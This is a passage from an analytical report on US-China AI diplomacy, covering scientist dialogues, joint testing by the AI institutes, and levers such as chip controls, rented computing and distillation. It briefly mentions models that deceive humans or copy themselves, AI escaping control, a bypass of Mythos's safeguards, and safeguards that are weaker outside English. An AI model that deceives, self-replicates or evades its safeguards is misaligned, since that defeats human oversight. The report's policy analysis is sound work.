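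| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements for AI emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and money for research into verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory testing and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | States to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and coordinate to prevent them |

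The early requests would have placed heavy duties on developers, and no leading developer appears to have adopted the one-third target. The Venice signatories added more detail on enforcement, suggesting that countries might let a company sell in their markets only if it met global safety standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

In London the scientists turned to cyberattacks, warning that within a year people with very little technical ability would be able to carry out some that only states can manage now. Neither government has any reason to want that. The warning is close to the subject Bessent announced in May 2026, which was keeping the most capable models away from non-state actors. Tsinghua reported the London statement on June 3, after Bessent's announcement, so the governments may well have influenced the scientists' choice of subject.

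The scientists still want rules for developers. In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow AI pioneer who had signed three of the earlier statements, joined about 400 researchers in calling for an international body to oversee how developers contain dangerous models, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

Like the Brookings dialogue, IDAIS has brought back some of the same people over time. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Gillian Hadfield, a Canadian legal scholar and economist, signed all of the first four statements. Fu Ying, a well-connected former diplomat, joined the scientists in signing three of them.

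The group has had easier access to officials in Beijing than in Washington. After the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice they met policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. IDAIS describes no similar session with American officials. The head of Singapore's AI safety institute signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and two people from a Chinese state think tank signed the Shanghai statement, but no serving American official signed any of the first four.

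### Did any of this reach an official text?

The Lima statement is the best candidate for a case where unofficial talks influenced official policy. Brookings had reported in April 2024 that the two unofficial teams agreed on human control over nuclear weapons use, and Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima that November. Two months later, Kahl told the Brookings event that the participants were proud of this. China had never made the commitment before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), so its position had changed.

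The American half of the agreement can be explained without the unofficial talks. The Pentagon had written the principle into its 2022 nuclear policy review while Kahl was its policy chief, so the American team was probably presenting its government's position. Before the Woodside summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the White House was interested in talking to China about limiting AI in nuclear command. Another expert interviewed for the same article thought that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. If so, Biden's officials might have secured the same sentence without the scholars' help.

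Still, the unofficial talks plausibly made it easier for Beijing to agree. Chinese experts, some of whom advise their government, had years to ask what the Americans meant by human control and to satisfy themselves that the phrase was not a trap. But no public account appears to trace the idea from these experts to Xi. The evidence that the talks helped is the order of events and the participants' own belief that they did.

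The evidence for IDAIS is weaker. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists in Chinese technology policy, Xi made his first known public reference to the loss of control over AI at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. The IDAIS scientists had been raising that danger with Chinese officials since 2024. But the *Forum* cautions that Xi may have meant something different from the scientists. An essay published in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal the day before his remarks seemed to use a broader idea of human control, which included preserving human judgment.

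Chinese authorities had also heard such warnings elsewhere. Zheng Nanning, an AI scientist who briefed the party's Politburo in April 2025, warned that summer that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee had told companies to be careful with models that might deceive humans, or copy or modify themselves. The IDAIS scientists drew up very similar red lines in Beijing the next month, and may have given international support to a worry that Chinese regulators already had.

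### How strong was the evidence for Pugwash?

Supporters of unofficial talks often point to the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. The conferences and one of their founders, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The conferences' best-known claim to influence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

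At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would make both superpowers less safe, because each would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. The Soviet participants were unconvinced, since a weapon that only protects people seemed obviously good. Premier Alexei Kosygin was still defending the Soviet view to President Lyndon Johnson in June 1967. A year later Moscow agreed to negotiate, and the resulting 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty reflected the argument the Americans had made in Udaipur.

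The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Pugwash and a smaller Soviet-American study group helped change Soviet thinking. Historians have better evidence for this influence than they do for Lima. The American argument was on record years before the Soviet government changed its position, Soviet scientists who heard it also advised their leaders, and participants later described the meetings' effect.

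But Moscow had other reasons to want limits on missile defences. Its own were expensive and would not have stopped a large attack. In September 1967, Washington announced that it would build a system too, which gave the Soviet Union a strong interest in limits. The scientists may have supplied arguments that leaders used once their interests had changed. That would still be a contribution, though a smaller one than persuading them.

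Another Pugwash idea is easier to trace but mattered less. In 1962 a group of American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed, unmanned earthquake sensors to detect secret underground nuclear tests. That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered in a letter to President Kennedy to accept a few of these sensors on Soviet territory. The two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so their 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, which made the sensors unnecessary.

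Both cases suggest that unofficial talks are better at supplying ideas than at making governments want an agreement. Soviet scientists also had an advantage that today's academics lack, because they worked on their country's weapons or advised those who did. The people who know the most about frontier AI mostly work for companies.

### What developers share, and with whom

American developers exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created in 2023. Carnegie Endowment (2023) described its purpose as sharing this information and improving practice. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum's executive director, Meserole, came from Brookings.

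In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models or safeguards, attempts at misuse, and capabilities that could threaten public safety. For example, if one company discovers a phrase that gets past its safeguards against biological weapons requests, the others can test it on their own models. The forum also publishes reports on topics such as setting risk thresholds, but the warnings that members exchange are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how often the companies use the arrangement.

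All the forum's members are American. A Chinese company would gain a lot from joining, but each warning contains instructions for defeating someone's safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of copying their models. American and Chinese companies are therefore unlikely to meet there.

Chinese companies have made pledges of their own. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign a set of safety commitments. The signatories promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, including the point at which a risk would become intolerable. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil society count, made after the February 2025 deadline, that found six of the 16 had fully kept their promises, four had partly kept them and six had fallen short. American and European companies made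 up most of that group, so the failure to keep such pledges is not specific to Chinese companies.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and be more open about their systems. These commitments overlap with the Seoul commitments but do not oblige a company to say when it would stop developing a dangerous model. The alliance has close ties to the state. Wei Kai, who chairs its general working group, works for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank.

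Wei also signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, as did a colleague who leads the alliance's work on AI governance. Their signatures are one of the clearer links between the scientists' meetings and the people who write rules for Chinese companies. This link is a likely route by which red lines that outsiders can verify, which the Shanghai statement asked for, could enter later versions of the pledges.

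IDAIS is also one of the few forums where staff of American and Chinese developers have signed the same statement. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, both signed in Venice. In Shanghai, Bowman signed alongside Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, but nobody from a leading American developer did. No employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of the first four statements. Staff from more American and Chinese companies contributed to the research agenda in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

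People sign such documents as individuals. Bowman also holds a university post, and Anthropic has no obligation to follow the statements' recommendations. The main benefit is that some engineers now know a counterpart they could call. The official plan for a warning channel includes no role for companies, so these contacts could help when a hospital's technicians need an answer from a developer on the other side of the Pacific.

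### The government institutes and their joint tests

Governments can do more than scholars or companies because they can pay for testing and act on the results. At the Seoul summit, the United States, Britain, eight other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on cooperation in AI safety, innovation and inclusivity. The law firm Freshfields does not list China among the signatories. The same group agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models.

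The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes that year.

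The members have run several joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in late 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a supplied text. They wanted to see whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and get comparable results. Small differences in how each institute set up the model affected the scores.

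Singapore led the second exercise, published in June 2025, which examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models with them, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The tests used ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Telugu, and covered harms such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. The AI model that graded the answers also made mistakes that human speakers had to correct, so a country that tested only in English with automatic grading could overestimate how safe a model is.

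The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led tests of their hacking skills. The institutes were again more interested in testing methods than in ranking models. They found that the final result was a poor guide without the record of each step, since an agent may fail to do harm only because it misunderstood the task or the test software broke.

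These results are useful, but they don't show whether any model is dangerous. The network began with subjects that involve few secrets, and mostly with models that testers could download. More sensitive tests, such as the British and American examination of Kimi K3 in July 2026, have involved fewer countries. Kenya and Canada have less reason than Britain to receive detailed results from hacking tests, and the United States has more to lose if those results leak.

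China was outside the network when it began and had not yet announced a formal institute, as Wasil and Durgin noted. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart, but it has not joined the network. Because the association is a group of universities, laboratories and think tanks rather than a single government agency, it is unclear who could commit Beijing to share test results. The association held a session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference that July, according to AI Safety in China.

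The work done so far doesn't seem to have required leaving China out. Chinese testers could have run the Mandarin prompts on a downloaded model without learning anything that endangered the other members, and they would probably have spotted more of the grading errors. Leaving China out makes more sense for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge. If the network plans to do more of these tests, admitting China now could make its members more guarded later.

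### Choosing between allies and the rival

Two other small groups leave China out, for different reasons. Under the Hiroshima Process, the G7 adopted principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Companies can report publicly on how they follow the code by answering a common set of questions, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has managed since early 2025. About twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no leading Chinese developer did. Nobody checks the answers, but using the same questions for every company makes it easier to see which companies left one unanswered.

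Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, aims to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined in February 2026. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, took part in the founding meeting but didn't sign then. The members want to depend less on suppliers that might use their position to coerce them. China is clearly the supplier they have most in mind, though the declaration doesn't name it.

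China could be invited into the Hiroshima Process, though agreeing on a text about democratic values would then be harder. Inviting it into Pax Silica would defeat that group's purpose. Washington can therefore reasonably work with allies on supply chains and still talk to Beijing about accidents. But Chinese officials see both policies at once. Xiao argued in the Tsinghua collection that technology alliances and export controls leave less room for cooperation on shared risks.

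The first two AI summits allow a rough comparison between talks with and without China. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and committed the signatories to little beyond further discussion. Six months later in Seoul, a smaller set of countries without China agreed to link their AI safety institutes, and within a year of Bletchley they were running joint tests. The smaller group got more done, but its members already had institutes or were building them, and most were American allies used to sharing technical information, so China's absence was only one of several differences.

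Allies don't always agree easily either. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration that China did sign. The Trump administration also blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for the kind of safety testing the network was meant to encourage. It lifted the block only on October 11, 2026.

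The right membership depends on the task. A warning about an escaped agent has to reach the country where the agent is doing damage, so a group without China can't replace the bilateral channel. Testing standards can start among allies and spread to other countries. Governments on good terms with both powers are best placed to help with that. Singapore, for example, belongs to the institutes' network and Pax Silica, and also brings Chinese and American researchers together. The Tsinghua centre also held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026).

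Beijing may not want to adopt methods that its rivals wrote without it. Chinese scholars seem more willing to start small. One, quoted by AI Safety in China around the time of the May 2026 summit, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested technical exchanges on testing and parallel scenario exercises. In a parallel exercise, both countries would run the same published test on the same downloaded model and compare only their scores. The network's first trial had almost the same design, and the two governments could repeat it without either joining the other's group.

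## What levers over frontier AI exist, and who holds them?

The US and Chinese governments discuss AI accidents with each other, but each can also damage the other's AI industry. In November 2026 Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips in the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the best-known account of where such power comes from, observes that the networks carrying money, goods and information tend to develop hubs, a few points through which much of the traffic passes. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut a rival off (the "chokepoint effect") and can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect", named after an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could see into every cell).

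A government with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compared the internet with the messaging network that banks use to arrange transfers. The United States and its allies could make the banking network hand over information and shut out a target such as Iran. On the internet, Washington could demand data from American companies without asking its allies, but it had no institutions that could cut off another state.

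Their argument was partly a reply to scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who held that global networks have many hubs, make countries depend on one another and become less lopsided over time. Frontier AI partly supports both views, because some stages of its production have a single supplier and others have many. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the stages using an index that sums the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

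The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because the Dutch company ASML makes them all. Gallium, a metal used in some kinds of chip, scores about 9,800 because nearly all of it comes from China. Rare-earth processing and advanced chip packaging each score 8,100, the amount that a supplier with 90% of a market adds to the score by itself. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, has three makers and scores 4,174. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, and the use of frontier models about 1,150.

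Akimitsu counts countries when scoring minerals but companies when scoring cloud computing and models, which makes American power look weaker than it is. Customers can choose among Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but all three must obey the US government.

### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It can do so because American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, although TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The restriction works slowly because Chinese developers keep the chips they already have and feel the shortage when they need a larger cluster for their next big training run.

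Washington has since agreed to allow some of the sales it had blocked. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, to approved Chinese customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that on January 15, 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for such chips and began judging each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the strict conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number that went to American customers, outside laboratories had to test the chips in the United States, and Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures. Chips that entered the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.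 The screening gives Washington some of the panopticon effect, since it learns who is buying.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to a July report, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing was keeping them out. Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to HeadTopics' *About 600,000 Nvidia H200 AI chips stored in Hong Kong*. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

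Beijing did let in some Nvidia H200 chips. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply to buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to explain how many it wanted and why. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for stopping and had no plans to ship more, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

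Beijing has turned away chips that Washington was ready to sell, so the promise of more H200s is a poor inducement in a negotiation. Newer chips would be a stronger one. Washington still bars Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China, but servers containing them were on offer there for more than 20 million yuan each. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump told Fox News in November that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once the chips are no longer the most advanced.

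Chinese companies have several ways around the restriction. They can buy smuggled chips, or weaker ones that comply with American rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. They could also try to buy through subsidiaries abroad, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department reminded sellers that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence wherever it is (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). In the longer term, they can use Chinese chips, mainly from Huawei.

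### The machines that make chips

Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep China from making its own advanced chips. The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019. The United States also claims authority over many foreign-made machines because they contain American technology or were made with it. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended this claim to more foreign-made equipment and tightened its controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

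Restricting sales of chipmaking machines is the slowest lever to take effect. A factory that cannot buy a machine today will make fewer or worse chips a few years from now, and AI developers will notice only then. The effect should also last longest, since China would have to learn to make many different machines, each with few suppliers. Chinese customers have weakened this lever by stockpiling machines in anticipation of tighter rules, and they accounted for nearly half of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2024. Those machines still need spare parts and service, which suppliers could withhold. That would have a smaller effect than blocking sales, but factories that already have the machines would feel it sooner.

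The United States cannot use this lever effectively on its own for long. If the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea kept selling China what American companies are barred from selling, American companies would lose the business with little effect on China.

### Rented computing abroad

Chinese developers that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them. As the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its export controls on chips, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented computing could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of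 2026 and a third a year later (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such renting by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is enough for research and small products but not for training a frontier model. A customer cannot avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of ten places, because data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

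Before they ship, chip suppliers must also find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the centre will not say, the rule presumes the supplier knows that a licence is required (Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). Data centres therefore have a strong reason to identify their clients, and Washington can learn who rents computing across much of the world even where it never refuses a licence. Chip shipments to the four South-East Asian countries and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is American. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) quotes the rule's reason, which is that these countries carry a higher than normal risk of chip diversion.

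Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Some companies reacted much sooner. The Financial Times reported on November 26 that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

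Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing it trains on, mostly from overseas providers. It usually leaves about six months between major releases. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects this gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and that Kimi K4 might slip to about mid-2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lose up to nine months relative to competitors.

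These forecasts are close to the worst case. BIS will consider applications individually, so some data centres may get licences. Moonshot is looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. The effect will also differ between developers. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on foreign data centres, while others train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

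The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. It had also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, which suggests it doubted its own authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that large-scale renting by Chinese companies has broken the rules since 2023. If a court disagreed, Congress could still grant the authority, and the House has already passed a bill that would do so.

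The BIS (2026) announcement unusually named the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's authors. In the AI dialogue, He Lifeng is therefore negotiating with Bessent, whose department helped write the restriction that China most wants to soften.

### Access to models

In June 2026, Washington used a letter to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Under existing export law, the Commerce Department can inform a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without writing a general rule or waiting for comments. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who called it the first use of export controls against access to a running model. American law had not usually treated a foreigner's remote use of software as an export. Reports at the time suggested that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown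 software flaws and write code to exploit them.

The order took effect immediately, but Washington had to soften it within weeks. A second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable became available to foreign customers again soon afterwards, with tighter guardrails.

The suspension achieved little against China. Anthropic and OpenAI already refused to serve customers there, so Chinese developers lost no access that they officially had. The companies interrupted mid-task were American or in friendly countries. The episode showed that Washington has the kind of authority over AI models that, in Farrell and Newman's account, it lacked over the internet. But it also gave foreign customers a reason to keep a second supplier, and the obvious choice is a Chinese open-weight model, which Washington cannot switch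 off.

The legal basis for controlling exports of model weights has also weakened. The November rule formally repealed a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, though BIS had never enforced it. The department can still send letters, but companies have no published standard for predicting when they will receive one.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Most developers do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese developers doing it with American models, which violates the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic set for their customers.

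On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic reported that month that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and connected part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

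In talks with Americans in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The technique is indeed common and not in itself illegal. The Americans object to the lack of permission and to the false accounts and resellers a company needs to send millions of questions to a service that has banned it. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. In the same report, an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

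American developers have more control over this lever than their government does. Because every question passes through their computers, they can look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and hide the reasoning that makes answers most useful for training. Companies therefore have both the panopticon effect, the ability to monitor users, and the chokepoint effect, the ability to cut them off.

Blocking distillation can have an effect within months. Kyle Chan told VOA that it hurts post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, and so delays the updates between flagship releases. A shortage of computing power has more effect on pretraining, the long first stage that builds a flagship's basic abilities. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one of The Business Times'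 unnamed sources. The rule on rented computing took effect too late to have caused that delay, but it may push the release into 2027.

As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's, according to a Reuters source other than the one who described its release plans. One developer's precautions protect its own models but may only shift the copying to a competitor's.

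### Rare earths and the trade truce

China's strongest lever, its control over rare earths, lies outside AI. Rare earths are seventeen metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, which go into cars, missiles, disk drives and the machines that make chips. China processes about 90% of the world's supply. When it began requiring export licences for some rare earths in April 2025, several carmakers had to halt production within two months because they kept only small stocks.

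On September 29, 2025, the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Ten days later China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, which applied worldwide and singled out uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October and reached a deal. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls and agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

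Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule after enforcing it for only six weeks, which is good evidence that the threat worked, although the United States also received wider trade concessions in return. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026 unless the department extended it, so both sides kept their measures ready for use.

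The threat remained in the background in Shenzhen. China had separately suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was due to expire at the end of November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. After the rule on rented computing, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing should hold back because new controls on rare earths would destroy the trade truce.

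This lever would slow frontier AI only indirectly. A shortage of magnets would close car factories and worry the Pentagon long before it delayed a training run, so the pressure on Washington would come from the car and defense industries. Beijing can use that pressure to win concessions on chips, but doing so would damage its whole trading relationship with the United States.

Other countries can escape their dependence on China by building refineries. Akimitsu found that for every mineral with reported reserves, control of the reserves is less concentrated than control of refining. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores and has no deposits of its own. China's position therefore depends on refineries that others could build, though this would take years. Akimitsu also points out that such minerals make up only a tiny share of a finished product's cost, so the danger is having no supply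 rather than paying a higher price. For the same reason, buyers could afford to pay much more for metal refined elsewhere.

### Open-weight models and market access

Chinese developers release the weights of their best-known models for free, and Beijing could stop them. Businesses and governments that build on Kimi or DeepSeek would keep the weights they had downloaded but would get no new ones. They would feel the loss over months, as closed models pulled ahead. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think Beijing might change course if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

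Withholding the weights would force users abroad to look elsewhere, and China's developers have relied on open releases to win those users despite having fewer chips. Washington, for its part, could restrict or ban the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. A source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there were worried about this, Singh reports. A ban would be hard to enforce against individuals who already have the files, but large companies would probably obey it.

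Both governments can also bargain with access to their goods markets. Each side can offer the tariff cuts that the Board of Trade is handling, or delay them if the AI talks go badly. Tariffs take effect quickly, but neither government can target them well because they hurt farmers and shoppers who have nothing to do with AI.

Access to its chip market gives Beijing a more precise lever. Nvidia earned billions of dollars in China in one quarter and wants to earn more, and its founder, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before Washington allowed H200 sales. He argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors, so Beijing did not need to make that case in Washington itself.

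### Power over companies at home

Washington and Beijing can each give orders to their own developers, such as Anthropic in the United States and Moonshot in China, but neither can order the other's companies to delay a release or share a test result. Any agreement on how developers should test models would therefore depend on each government's power over its own companies.

The US government's authority over AI developers has grown quickly. The letter to Anthropic showed that a department can take a model out of use within days. Woodward and Rogoyski note that an executive order of June 2026 set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. They add that other leading developers have reportedly let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. These arrangements depend heavily on the president, and a successor could drop them.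 Companies could also challenge them in court.

Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment. Beijing's power goes well beyond such rules, as the H200 affair showed. Companies badly wanted 600,000 chips but did without most of them because officials withheld permission. The same officials could presumably make developers delay a dangerous model or keep its weights private, though Beijing has so far used its power mainly to control content and build up a domestic chip industry.

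A government's agencies can disagree, which makes its power at home easy to overestimate. WilmerHale took the odd wording of the BIS announcement as a sign that American agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule on rented computing. A Chinese negotiator who wins over one department may find that another makes the final decision.

### Why levers lose their force

Using a lever gives the target a reason to find a substitute. For years, the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and even after it stopped in 2000, it could still deny the service in a crisis. The possibility of losing the signal was enough to make Europe, Russia and China build their own satellite systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that all three spent heavily on them, including Europe, which had been allied with Washington for decades.

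Huawei's chips are now the most important substitute. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train models on its Ascend processors. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" that will show whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen for a while, but thinks the shift to Chinese chips could later leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. His proposed test is how well a Chinese model performs when trained entirely on Chinese chips.

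Stockpiling gives a country time for that work. A country that expects a restriction stocks up first, as Chinese chipmakers did with ASML's machines and as American manufacturers can do with gallium. Long public debate over whether to impose a control therefore weakens it before it takes effect. The 90-day deadline for existing data centres has some of the same effect, because Chinese developers can use the time to finish training runs.

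Training to a given level of performance also takes less computing over time. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that lost half its computing would reach the same level eight months late. A country that lost a quarter, roughly the share China is thought to rent abroad, would be a little over three months late. Moonshot rents much more than a quarter, which is consistent with its longer expected delay.

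American developers also benefit from cheaper training, and they have more chips to use it on. Chip restrictions can therefore preserve a lead for years without preventing a rival from eventually gaining any particular ability. They may be enough if Washington wants China to remain behind, but they can't permanently stop Chinese open-weight models from reaching the hacking skill that Mythos had in spring 2026, and can only provide some months to prepare.

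Software and ideas are the hardest things to control. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

### When one lever weakens another

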